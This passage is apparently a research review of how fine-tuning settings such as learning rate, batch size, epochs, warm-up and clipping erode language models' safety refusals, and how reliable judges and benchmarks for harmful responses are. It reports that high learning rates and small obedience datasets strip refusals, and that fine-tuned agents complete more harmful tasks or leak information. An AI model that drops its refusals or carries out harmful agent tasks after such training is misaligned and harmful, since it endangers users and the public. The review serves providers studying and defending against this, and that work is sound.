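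The theory describes training as a continuous path, on which time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the epochs should therefore leave the model in about the same place. But in Kim and colleagues' sweep, lower learning rates preserved more safety even with extra epochs, which suggests that the size of each step also matters.

Studies differ on how quickly the damage occurs, and the reason is unclear. Qi and colleagues saw most of it within ten steps, whereas *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports a slow decline followed by a collapse. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while its weights moved quickly in the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A basin with a steep edge would produce that pattern. The second experiment used LoRA and a learning rate four times lower, so the two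 may show similar processes at different speeds, but they also used different models and data.

The same paper's learning-rate tests offer the most direct comparison of the size and direction of training updates. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the riskiest Dolly examples, cutting the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001, which makes updates smaller, reduced its harmful response rate from 71.27% to 13.9%. Training on the safest examples at the higher learning rate produced a harmful response rate of only 2.55%. A learning rate that is low enough for one customer's data may therefore be too high for another's.

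## How far can measurements of lost safety be trusted?

Experiments on training settings usually come down to comparing harmful response rates. To measure one, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, sample an answer to each, and use a judge to label the answers. For *N* requests, the rate is

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

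Here $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the model's answer, and *J* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The requests, the sampling and the judge can each make a training setting look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### The judge and the sampling

The simplest way to judge whether an answer is safe is to search it for refusal phrases, as Peng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses this method for one of its safety tests. The method scores gibberish the same as instructions for a crime, and it counts an answer as safe if the model apologizes and then helps anyway.

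Many researchers instead ask a language model to judge the answers, but the results depend on how they word its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests caused most of the variation, with a harmful response rate that varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. Reporting copyright separately would therefore remove much of the variation from the overall results.

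A judge is more likely to distort a comparison of two settings if its errors depend on what training has changed than if it is equally strict with every model. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Customers often fine-tune a model to change its style, so a judge may make different errors before and after training.

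Sampling also adds randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed altered the verdict on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of these changes cancel out over hundreds of requests, so the overall rate is steadier than any single verdict.

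### One-word answers and conflicting verdicts

Fine-tuning can also produce answers that safety judges handle badly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion) on five harmless datasets. The datasets contained general instructions (Alpaca), math word problems (GSM8k), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ).

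They used adapter ranks of 16 and 64, and trained adapters either on all of a model's linear layers or only on the query and value matrices in its attention mechanism. In total, they did 80 training runs of five epochs each. After every epoch, they tested the model on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used two judges to assess its answers. One was the classifier Llama Guard 3. The other came with SORRY-Bench, one of the four collections, and labels whether an answer fulfills the request.

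The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter. After training on ARC, some models also gave single-letter answers to harmful requests, and Llama Guard labeled many of these unsafe. The version of Qwen3-4B that scored best on ARC had a harmful response rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. Much of that rise may come from Llama Guard's errors, because a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request. A higher learning rate could make this worse by teaching the one-letter format more thoroughly, and a researcher would then mistake the model's reduced ability to converse for a loss of safety.

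Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how low a probability another language model assigns to a text. They used GPT-2 for this and found that Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness rose with the perplexity of its answers. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the customer's task. For a model trained on ARC, that would mean multiple-choice questions about harmful acts.

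The two judges' results also differed for coherent answers. After training on Alpaca, every model complied with more requests than Llama Guard labeled harmful, because some answers were safe without being refusals. For the smallest Llama model, the harmful response rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance generally rose, so the two judges' results support opposite conclusions about whether extra epochs damage safety.

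The choice of test requests could also reverse a result. After training on GSM8k, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses much less often than before on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had used GPT-4o to select requests with clearly harmful intent for BeaverTails-Intent, whereas SORRY-Bench also includes requests for medical, financial or legal advice. If the model became more careful with advice but more willing to help with crimes, an average over all the requests could hide the more serious change.

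### Five runs of the same experiment

Two training runs can give different results even when the data, settings, requests and judge are all fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They tested with SORRY-Bench's 440 requests and the benchmark's own judge.

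Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every combination of model and dataset, so random variation doesn't explain the basic effect. But random variation could easily hide a difference between two settings. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the Llama models and made no clear difference for the Mistral ones. The Llama ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have concluded the opposite.

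Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the data or the training process caused the damage. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers even made the model slightly safer. The content or format of the data therefore seems to matter more than training itself. A study of settings could use the same control to see how much damage a setting does when the model learns almost nothing new from the data.

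Compliance is also a poor measure of how harmful an answer is. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative over politics, the fine-tuned Llama model wrote a vague remark about the economy and the Mistral model wrote a list of abuse. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both as compliance. Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90.

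### Training language and test language

Most safety tests are in English, but many customers train and use their models in other languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages and used them to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested 357 models on SORRY-Bench, both in English and in a translation into the training language that native speakers had checked.

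After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An English test would probably have missed this, since the same model generally became less compliant in English after training in other languages.

The test language can reverse the apparent effect of a training setting. Hawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Hindi data with two values of the LoRA scaling factor (alpha divided by rank).

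| Test language | Before training | Scaling factor 2 | Scaling factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Hindi | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |

The larger factor made the model more compliant with harmful requests in English, but in Hindi it appeared to make the model safer than it was before training.

A low rate of compliance with harmful requests can also mean that training has damaged the model. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but also with fewer harmless ones. When Hawkins and colleagues extended training to five epochs, compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero, which they attribute to a collapse in the models' abilities. If they had measured only harmful requests, the longer training would have seemed to make the models safer.

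Translation also adds some error. SORRY-Bench translated answers back into English before scoring them because its judge works in English. In a manual check, 91% to 99% of translations were accurate for most languages, but only 74% were for Irish and Tagalog.

### Attempts at common tests

Readers can't easily compare results if every research group uses different data, requests and judges. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning. Researchers had tested more than 60% of them on a combination of datasets used for no other method.

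SafeTuneBed is a software toolkit meant to fix this. It offers seven training datasets, with and without harmful examples mixed in, and shared tests of safety and general ability. Its developers demonstrated it on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and reported both a GPT-4o-mini harmfulness score and an attack success rate based on refusal phrases. The phrase list includes "illegal" and "OpenAI", so an answer could count as a refusal just for containing either word.

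The toolkit is better suited for comparing protective methods than for comparing training settings. Its default schedules follow earlier papers and differ widely between datasets. The default for GSM8k is 50 epochs with a batch size of 5, or about 50,000 steps for its 5,000 examples. For Alpaca, it is one epoch with a batch size of 64, or roughly 780 steps. If a model loses more safety after training on one dataset than on the other, the cause could be the data or the schedule.

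Its successor, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), runs 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of a model and a type of training. It then reports the most harmful result among the models that lost no more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can select broken models. In one case it selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

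*TamperBench* also shows that safety tests agree only loosely. Its main safety score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with three others, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using the same test makes results comparable, but that test can still miss a kind of harm that another would detect.

### Small models and chat refusals

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Llama models appear in nearly every study. Results for Llama may not hold for other families. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, training on math problems raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful response rate from 5.1% to 6.9% but cut Qwen3-4B's from 27.0% to 8.5%. *TamperBench* includes models of 32 and 70 billion parameters but trains those only on harmful data.

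Researchers have tested a few hosted models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All are much older than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google now lets customers tune. Results from hosted models are also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't separate the effect of the training settings from that of any safeguards the provider has added. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets through OpenAI's service, it became less compliant with harmful requests, whereas open models became more compliant. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or use.

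Nearly all of these studies measure whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Refusal is a poor guide to the safety of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and can cause harm directly. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless web or coding tasks and then gave them both harmless and harmful tasks.

| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
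|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Qwen refused more harmful tasks after training but also completed four times as many as before. GPT-4o-mini also completed more, but its refusals barely changed, so the increase may largely reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. Counting only refusals would have made Qwen look safer and GPT-4o-mini look almost unchanged.

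One of the few tests on a larger model also involves agents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6% of runs of a simulated scenario before training on harmless examples of tool use, and in 15.5% after.

Safety may last longer in some agents than in chat models. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied legitimate requests that carry risks, such as a request to free disk space that could lead an agent to delete important files. Four open models acted unsafely at first, so Plaut gave them safety training and then trained them to be more helpful. On average, they kept 84% of the safety gain. Both stages used direct preference optimization, and the second penalized movement away from the safety-trained model, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning might preserve less.

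### Comparing two settings fairly

A low learning rate may reduce the harmful response rate only because the model learns less of the customer's task. A fair comparison of learning rates therefore needs models that perform the task equally well. If a model reaches 80% accuracy after one epoch at a high learning rate and after four epochs at a low one, researchers should compare the safety of those two checkpoints rather than checkpoints trained for the same number of epochs.

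Neither of the two studies that account most carefully for ability quite compares methods at equal task performance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues pick the most accurate checkpoint for each method, as a customer probably would, but the methods can still end at different accuracies. *TamperBench* excludes badly damaged models using a limit based on a general knowledge test, but that test doesn't show whether a model has learned the customer's task. Equal performance matters for agents too, because a setting that teaches a model more skill can increase the number of harmful tasks it completes without making it more willing to attempt them.

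Researchers also need to repeat each run. The nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues found across five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, if the results follow a normal distribution. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so an 11-point gap could plausibly be chance. With five runs of each setting, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would fall to about 2.4 points, and a five-point gap would begin to suggest a real difference. This is a rough estimate from the study's most variable case, and other models may need fewer runs.

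Changing one setting can unintentionally change another. For example, a smaller batch size or a larger dataset also means more training steps. Fraser and colleagues warn that researchers who compare such training runs can't tell which change affected safety.

Testers should give both models the same requests in the languages their users speak, and people should check a sample of the judge's labels on each model's answers. The test should also check whether the models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, one of the collections Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew on, contains 250 harmless requests for this purpose, but they used only its 200 harmful ones, so their harmful response rates can't show whether a model that became safer also began refusing ordinary questions.

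These precautions multiply the number of training runs, but the cost can be modest for a small hosted model. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to train GPT-4o-mini on Dolly once, so ten runs, five for each of two settings, would have cost about $380.

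## How much do learning rate, batch size and number of epochs matter?

The learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs together limit how far training can move a model's weights. The last two set the number of steps: training on 10,000 examples for three epochs takes 1,875 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 469 at a batch size of 64. With AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, a rough limit on how far any weight can travel follows from the learning rate and the number of steps:

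$$\text{total movement} \lesssim \text{learning rate} \times \text{steps}$$

At a learning rate of 0.00002, the limit on how far a weight can move is about 0.038 for the longer job and 0.009 for the shorter one. Weights usually move less than this because successive steps partly cancel out. A customer can quadruple the limit by using four times the learning rate, four times the epochs or a quarter of the batch size. The evidence suggests that the learning rate affects lost safety more than epochs or batch size do, so a provider may not be able to cap only the product of learning rate and number of steps and leave each setting free.

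### The first grid of settings

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with each of eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. The model's harmful response rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was 0.3% before this training.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
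| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmful response rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the harmful response rate by a factor of less than 1.5, even though it multiplied the number of steps by eight.

Two of these runs show that total movement doesn't fully explain the loss of safety behavior. The dataset had about 50,000 examples, so the run with the lower learning rate and a batch size of 16 took about 3,100 steps, and its movement limit was about 0.06. The run with the higher learning rate and a batch size of 128 took about 390 steps, with a limit of about 0.02. The second run took fewer, larger steps and could move the weights only a third as far, yet its harmful response rate was 34.2%, compared with 23.6% for the first. Qi and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and small batches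 make updates larger and less stable.

The batch size results are less certain than the learning rate results. With 330 test requests, the difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is a single answer. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift compliance by up to nine points, more than the gap between any two neighboring batch sizes here. The gaps between the two learning rates are larger, at 16 to 23 points. The grid also doesn't measure task performance, so the safer models may be safer only because they learned less.

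### How much better settings can help

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several batches before each update and so works much like a larger batch. They gave the gentler settings more epochs so that the models had time to learn. In both models, lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation reduced harmful responses, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed similar.

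They then compared their default settings with the best ones they found, adding two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3. Each cell shows the default result, then the tuned one.

| Test after training on Dolly | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (AdvBench) | 15.96% → 4.62% | 63.46% → 13.27% | 49.04% → 18.27% |
| Harmful answers to SafetyInstruct requests | 8.6% → 5.0% | 30.6% → 6.2% | 14.9% → 2.0% |
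| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 57.50% → 48.85% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 79.95% → 65.65% |
| Compliance with harmless prompts | 80.48% → 74.76% | 88.57% → 80.00% | 82.86% → 77.62% |
| Factual accuracy (TruthfulQA) | 32.58 → 37.22 | 32.45 → 42.61 | 37.27 → 40.59 |

The AdvBench figures for Llama come from counting refusal phrases, while a GPT-4o judge scored the other tests. Tuning removed most of the harmful answers to direct requests. It helped much less with disguised requests, and the tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers to nearly half of them. Kim and colleagues don't report scores for the starting models on these tests, so some of the remaining failures may have existed before training.

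The size of the improvement also depends on the default settings. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a total batch size of 16 (8 on each of two processors). They describe this as Qi and colleagues' setup, but Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended batch size of 128 for harmless data. In the 2023 grid, 16 was the most harmful batch size.

Two groups fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, then tested it on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and counted refusal phrases. Kim and colleagues got a harmful response rate of 18.46% with their default settings and 8.08% with their best. Qi and colleagues got 5.2% using Meta's recommended settings, without searching for better ones. Differences in prompts or phrase lists may account for part of the gap between the groups, but much of the gain from tuning may come from avoiding default settings that were unusually damaging to safety.

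### Did the tuned models stay useful?

Kim and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that better settings preserve usefulness. The tuned models refused or failed to answer more harmless prompts, by 5.7 percentage points for Llama, 8.6 for Qwen and 5.2 for Phi-3.

We can't tell whether these drops are new over-refusal, because the starting models' scores are missing here too. Training on Dolly may have made the models more willing to answer everything, harmful or not. If so, the gentler settings would have preserved the models' original caution rather than adding to it. Those settings would still work less well for a customer who wanted a less cautious model.

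The MT-Bench results are also inconclusive. Tuning raised Llama's score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 after training on Dolly and lowered it from 4.98 to 4.67 after training on Alpaca. But Kim and colleagues also report a score of 3.88 for what appears to be the same default Dolly model that scored 4.46, and that difference of 0.58 is larger than either effect of tuning.

MT-Bench is also an imperfect measure of what a customer's training achieved. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.27 on the official leaderboard, well above all of these fine-tuned models. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but training seems to have made Llama worse at following instructions. Equal MT-Bench scores may therefore mean that two settings did similar damage to general ability, and they don't show that a model can learn a difficult new task just as well at a lower learning rate.

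### Do more epochs do more damage?

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of epochs on Alpaca. For Llama, they used the lower learning rate and a batch size of 128.

| Model | Before training | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |

The damage to safety behavior came in the first epoch, and training for five epochs did no more harm than training for one. Qi and colleagues suggest that longer training causes overfitting, which also makes the models worse at answering harmful requests.

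Kim and colleagues argue instead that epochs make little difference at a high learning rate, such as 0.00005, because the model goes wrong early and doesn't recover. At a lower learning rate, they found that the harmful response rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while the MT-Bench score held at about 3.9. But their explanation doesn't fit the earlier Llama result, because Qi and colleagues varied the epochs at 0.00002, which is Kim and colleagues' default learning rate.

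In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' five-epoch runs, harmful response rates generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3-4B was safer than before. Only the smallest Llama model ended with a higher average rate. The researchers say it isn't yet clear why the rates fell.

In Hawkins and colleagues' multilingual study, models trained for three epochs usually complied with harmful requests in English about as often as models trained for one. When the requests were in the training language, three epochs sometimes led to less compliance than one. After five epochs, compliance often fell to zero in both English and the training language.

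The learning rate schedule may explain some of the difference between these last two studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues started at 0.0002 and reduced the rate steadily, so it averaged about 0.00018 in the first epoch and 0.00002 in the fifth. Hawkins and colleagues kept the rate constant and used a high LoRA scaling factor, which they estimate made the effective rate about 0.0004. Their updates in the fifth epoch were therefore about 20 times larger than those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. A declining rate could explain why damage stops growing in later epochs, but not why refusals return.

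The number of training steps in an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset. At a batch size of 16, one epoch takes about 138 steps on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 2,201 multiple-choice science questions and about 800 on their 12,750 Alpaca examples. The researchers sometimes cut the batch size to 8 or 4 to save memory, which would have doubled or quadrupled the number of steps.

Each extra epoch can matter a lot on a tiny dataset. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to make it obedient, its harmful response rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 54.2% after three epochs, which was only three steps at a batch size of 10. These were deliberate attacks, but they show that the flat results on Alpaca don't apply to every dataset. Alpaca is so large that even one epoch takes hundreds of steps.

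### Is the recovery real?

A harmful response rate can fall because the model has started refusing again or because it can no longer write a usable answer. Comparing different measures can help show which explanation is right.

For the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, Qi and colleagues both used GPT-4 as a judge and counted refusal phrases. GPT-4 gives its top harm score only to answers that fully carry out the request, so a model that becomes incoherent will look safer. Counting refusal phrases will make the same model look less safe.

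| Measure of harmful answers | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge, top score | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| No refusal phrase | 44.6% | 37.9% | 37.3% |

Both measures fell between the first and third epochs, which suggests that the model actually refused more often. Between the third and fifth, GPT-4's rate fell by another 4.3 points while the use of refusal phrases barely changed. This fits Qi and colleagues' suggestion that the answers were getting worse, but the second drop is only about 14 answers, so chance could also explain it.

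Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to a general collapse in the models' abilities, because accuracy on the customer's task rose in nearly all cases while harmful answers declined. The evidence is strongest for math problems and science questions with written reasoning, where the models still had to produce full answers. We can conclude little from the decline in harmful answers about models that had begun giving one-letter or one-word answers, or about the smallest Llama model, whose compliance generally rose.

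The zero rates in Hawkins and colleagues' five-epoch runs probably reflect lost ability, as they conclude. Their judge labels an incoherent answer as noncompliant, and a constant learning rate, a high scaling factor and only 1,000 examples together make overfitting likely. Testing the same checkpoints on harmless requests would help confirm this, since a model that has recovered its safety should still answer them.

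The recovery therefore seems partly real in some runs and misleading in others. A provider can't rely on extra epochs to restore refusals while the cause is unknown, especially since the extra training can ruin a model at a higher learning rate.

### Warm-up, clipping and early stopping

Safety can decline within the first few training steps, so a provider might use a warm-up, which starts the learning rate low and raises it gradually. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment used a ten-step warm-up with a loss that protects the opening tokens of an answer. This loss initially has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning, so early steps could break the model's safety before the protection takes effect.

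A short warm-up reduces how far weights move early in training but doesn't stop them from moving. If the learning rate rises evenly over ten steps, those steps can move a weight by about 5.5 times the full rate instead of 10 times, and later steps are full size. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, the warm-up covered 5% of training, or about 117 steps for the math dataset, and harmful response rates still generally rose in the first two epochs. They didn't train without a warm-up for comparison, so the warm-up may have prevented some damage.

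The right warm-up length may also depend on the model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal, and finds that it drifts fastest early in training. The researchers therefore constrained this drift more strongly at first, which they also call a warm-up, although it doesn't change the learning rate. About four epochs of stronger constraint were enough for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Qwen2 needed about 16. If learning-rate warm-up follows a similar pattern, ten steps would be far too short for some models.

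Gradient clipping limits the size of unusually large gradients. If a gradient *g* is longer than a chosen threshold *c*, the software shrinks it to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Kim and colleagues found that clipping reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful response rate on direct requests from 15.96% to 9.62% after training on Dolly, about half the improvement they got from tuning the settings. Compliance with harmless prompts fell to 73.33%, slightly lower than with the tuned settings, so clipping did worse on both measures.

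Clipping may do little partly because AdamW already rescales gradients. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, AdamW's steps stay almost the same size, so clipping mainly helps with occasional spikes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1.0 in all their runs and still saw safety decline early on. Clipping takes little compute and is unlikely to bother customers, but the evidence doesn't support using it as the main safeguard.

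A more elaborate option is an optimizer called ASAM, which favors weights around which the loss changes slowly. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the early collapse in refusals after training on small harmless datasets, but the protection weakened as the datasets grew.

Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out examples stops improving. Developers use it to prevent overfitting, but it could end training at a bad point for safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer by training them on another model's safe answers. Loss on held-out examples leveled off or began rising after two epochs, so early stopping would have ended training at about that point. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety was generally worst in the first two epochs.

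Those two studies used different data, so they don't prove that early stopping is harmful. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, early stopping often wouldn't have ended training sooner, because the last epoch usually had the highest accuracy. A provider that saves a checkpoint after each epoch could instead test several for both safety and accuracy, and offer the customer the best one that passes.

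### Larger and newer models

Most of the detailed sweeps use Llama 2 or models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Hawkins and colleagues ran a partial test on newer models, comparing LoRA scaling factors of 2 and 8. The larger factor works much like a fourfold increase in the learning rate. They trained for one epoch on English, Portuguese or Hindi data and averaged the results over three seeds. The figures below show compliance with harmful requests in English.

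| Model | Before training | Factor 2 (English / Portuguese / Hindi) | Factor 8 (English / Portuguese / Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% / 36.8% / 44.8% | 65.5% / 72.0% / 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% / 42.1% / 43.0% | 38.4% / 49.5% / 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% / 68.6% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 72.5% / 36.5% |

Larger updates made Gemma and Llama more compliant with harmful requests in every training language. Gemma changed most. After training on English data, its compliance rose by 14 points with the smaller factor and 35 with the larger one. The Qwen model became less compliant under both factors, possibly because training damaged it. The results for Gemma and Llama support the older finding that large updates are risky, but using the smaller factor didn't prevent all the damage.

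Hawkins and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 8B and 14B Qwen models, using only the smaller factor. Llama became more compliant with harmful requests in English, while the Qwen models generally became less compliant. This suggests that differences between model families persist at larger sizes, but measuring how sensitive these models are to update size would require training them with more than one factor.

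The distillation experiments suggest that some training data can undermine safety even at a low learning rate. The researchers tried learning rates from 0.0002 down to 0.00001, a twentyfold range, and between one and five epochs, and no setting improved safety overall. More epochs led to similar increases in successful jailbreaks or, in some cases, to more invalid answers. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002 also made the models easier to jailbreak, and models of 12 to 14 billion parameters lost safety too. Because the researchers trained on answers to unsafe prompts, the result may not carry over to ordinary customer data.

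*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of the learning rate depended on both the model and the new task, and that high rates could damage old skills without improving the new one. It found no learning rate that was safe for every model. Although the paper measured lost general skills rather than harmful answers, its results cast doubt on a single limit for every model and task.

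None of these sweeps covers a model larger than 14 billion parameters. A provider with a much larger model would have to run its own sweep, since the results so far don't show whether the safe range of learning rates widens or narrows with model size.

### What a lower learning rate costs the customer

Some customers would lose almost no task performance from a lower learning rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. A run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch than the run that performed best on the task scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older skills. The task had 97 test examples, so the loss was about one example, averaged over three seeds.

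Their set of older skills covered nine categories. Two were about safety (refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks), and the other seven were abilities such as coding and math. The 9.27-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much safety the gentler settings preserved, since a large loss of refusals could go unnoticed in the average if the other skills held up.

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the settings that improve the customer's task the most while keeping losses below a limit:

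$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda} \Delta_{\text{task}}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda) \le \epsilon$$

λ is the training settings, the two Δ terms are the changes in task performance and older skills, and ε is the largest acceptable loss. A provider could replace the average of older skills with a safety score, so that good math results couldn't make up for a drop in refusals. It would have to train several versions of each customer's model, though Joshi and colleagues describe ways to reduce this work, such as testing on a small subset of the older skills.

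Earlier work also found cases where a low learning rate did not hurt performance. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) tested rates from 0.00002 to 0.0001 on IBM's Granite 7B. The lowest rate gave the best results on most benchmarks and comparable results on the rest.

Harder tasks can be different. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on examples of step-by-step reasoning and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition math problems.

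| Training | AIME24 (math) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| Learning rate 0.00005, 1 epoch | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, 1 epoch | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, 2 epochs | 39.0% | 41.6% |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the model's score on the math problems by 15.6 points after one epoch. A second epoch recovered about two-thirds of that but doubled the training cost. If an API limited both settings, a customer would be left with the lower score. The lower rate also damaged instruction following more, contrary to the usual pattern. The experiment shows that a lower learning rate doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities, but it can't show what happens to refusals because the starting model hadn't gone through ordinary assistant training.

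*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) found a similar conflict in two 3-billion-parameter models across three tasks. Standard fine-tuning gave the best task performance but badly damaged general abilities. Customers judge a service mainly by how well the model does their task, so they may notice a lower task score long before they notice weaker refusals.

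### What limits on epochs and batch size would cost

A cap on epochs would affect customers with small datasets most. In OpenAI's ten-example demonstration, ten epochs at a batch size of one came to about 100 steps. A three-epoch limit would have reduced that to 30. A customer with 50,000 examples could still train for 150,000 steps at that batch size under the same limit.

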